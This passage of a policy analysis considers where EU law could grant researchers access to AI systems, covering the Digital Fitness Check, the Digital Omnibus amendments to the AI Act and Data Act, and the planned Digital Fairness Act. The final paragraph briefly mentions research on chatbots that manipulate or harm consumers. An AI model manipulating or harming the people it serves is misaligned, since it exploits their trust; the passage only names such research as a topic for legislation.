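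The Commission launched its Digital Fitness Check alongside the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to examine how EU digital laws work together, according to data.europa.eu. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check* reports that the Commission will next study how the laws interact and whether their concepts are consistent. The Fitness Check could identify the gap in researcher access, but it is an evaluation rather than a bill.

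The political mood favours fewer rules. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published on 4 November, says Virkkunen intends to continue a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation. Supporters of a right of access might therefore do better to present it as a replacement for overlapping procedures. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* calls for a fully redrafted Data (Economy) Act, which could include such a right, although the redraft would take years.

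The Digital Omnibus is still before Parliament. The title of the Council of the EU's April draft lists the AI Act and the Data Act among the laws it would amend, but not the Digital Services Act. An amendment adding researcher access to the AI Act would therefore fit the proposal more easily than one widening Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. No amendment of either kind has attracted public attention.

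A right of access could also go in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission was expected to propose at the end of 2026. According to IAPP, consumer groups support the law as a way to tackle manipulative design and protect minors, while companies fear it will repeat existing rules. The law would suit research on chatbots that manipulate or harm consumers, so it might help Project A. A right of access for Project B would fit better in the AI Act.
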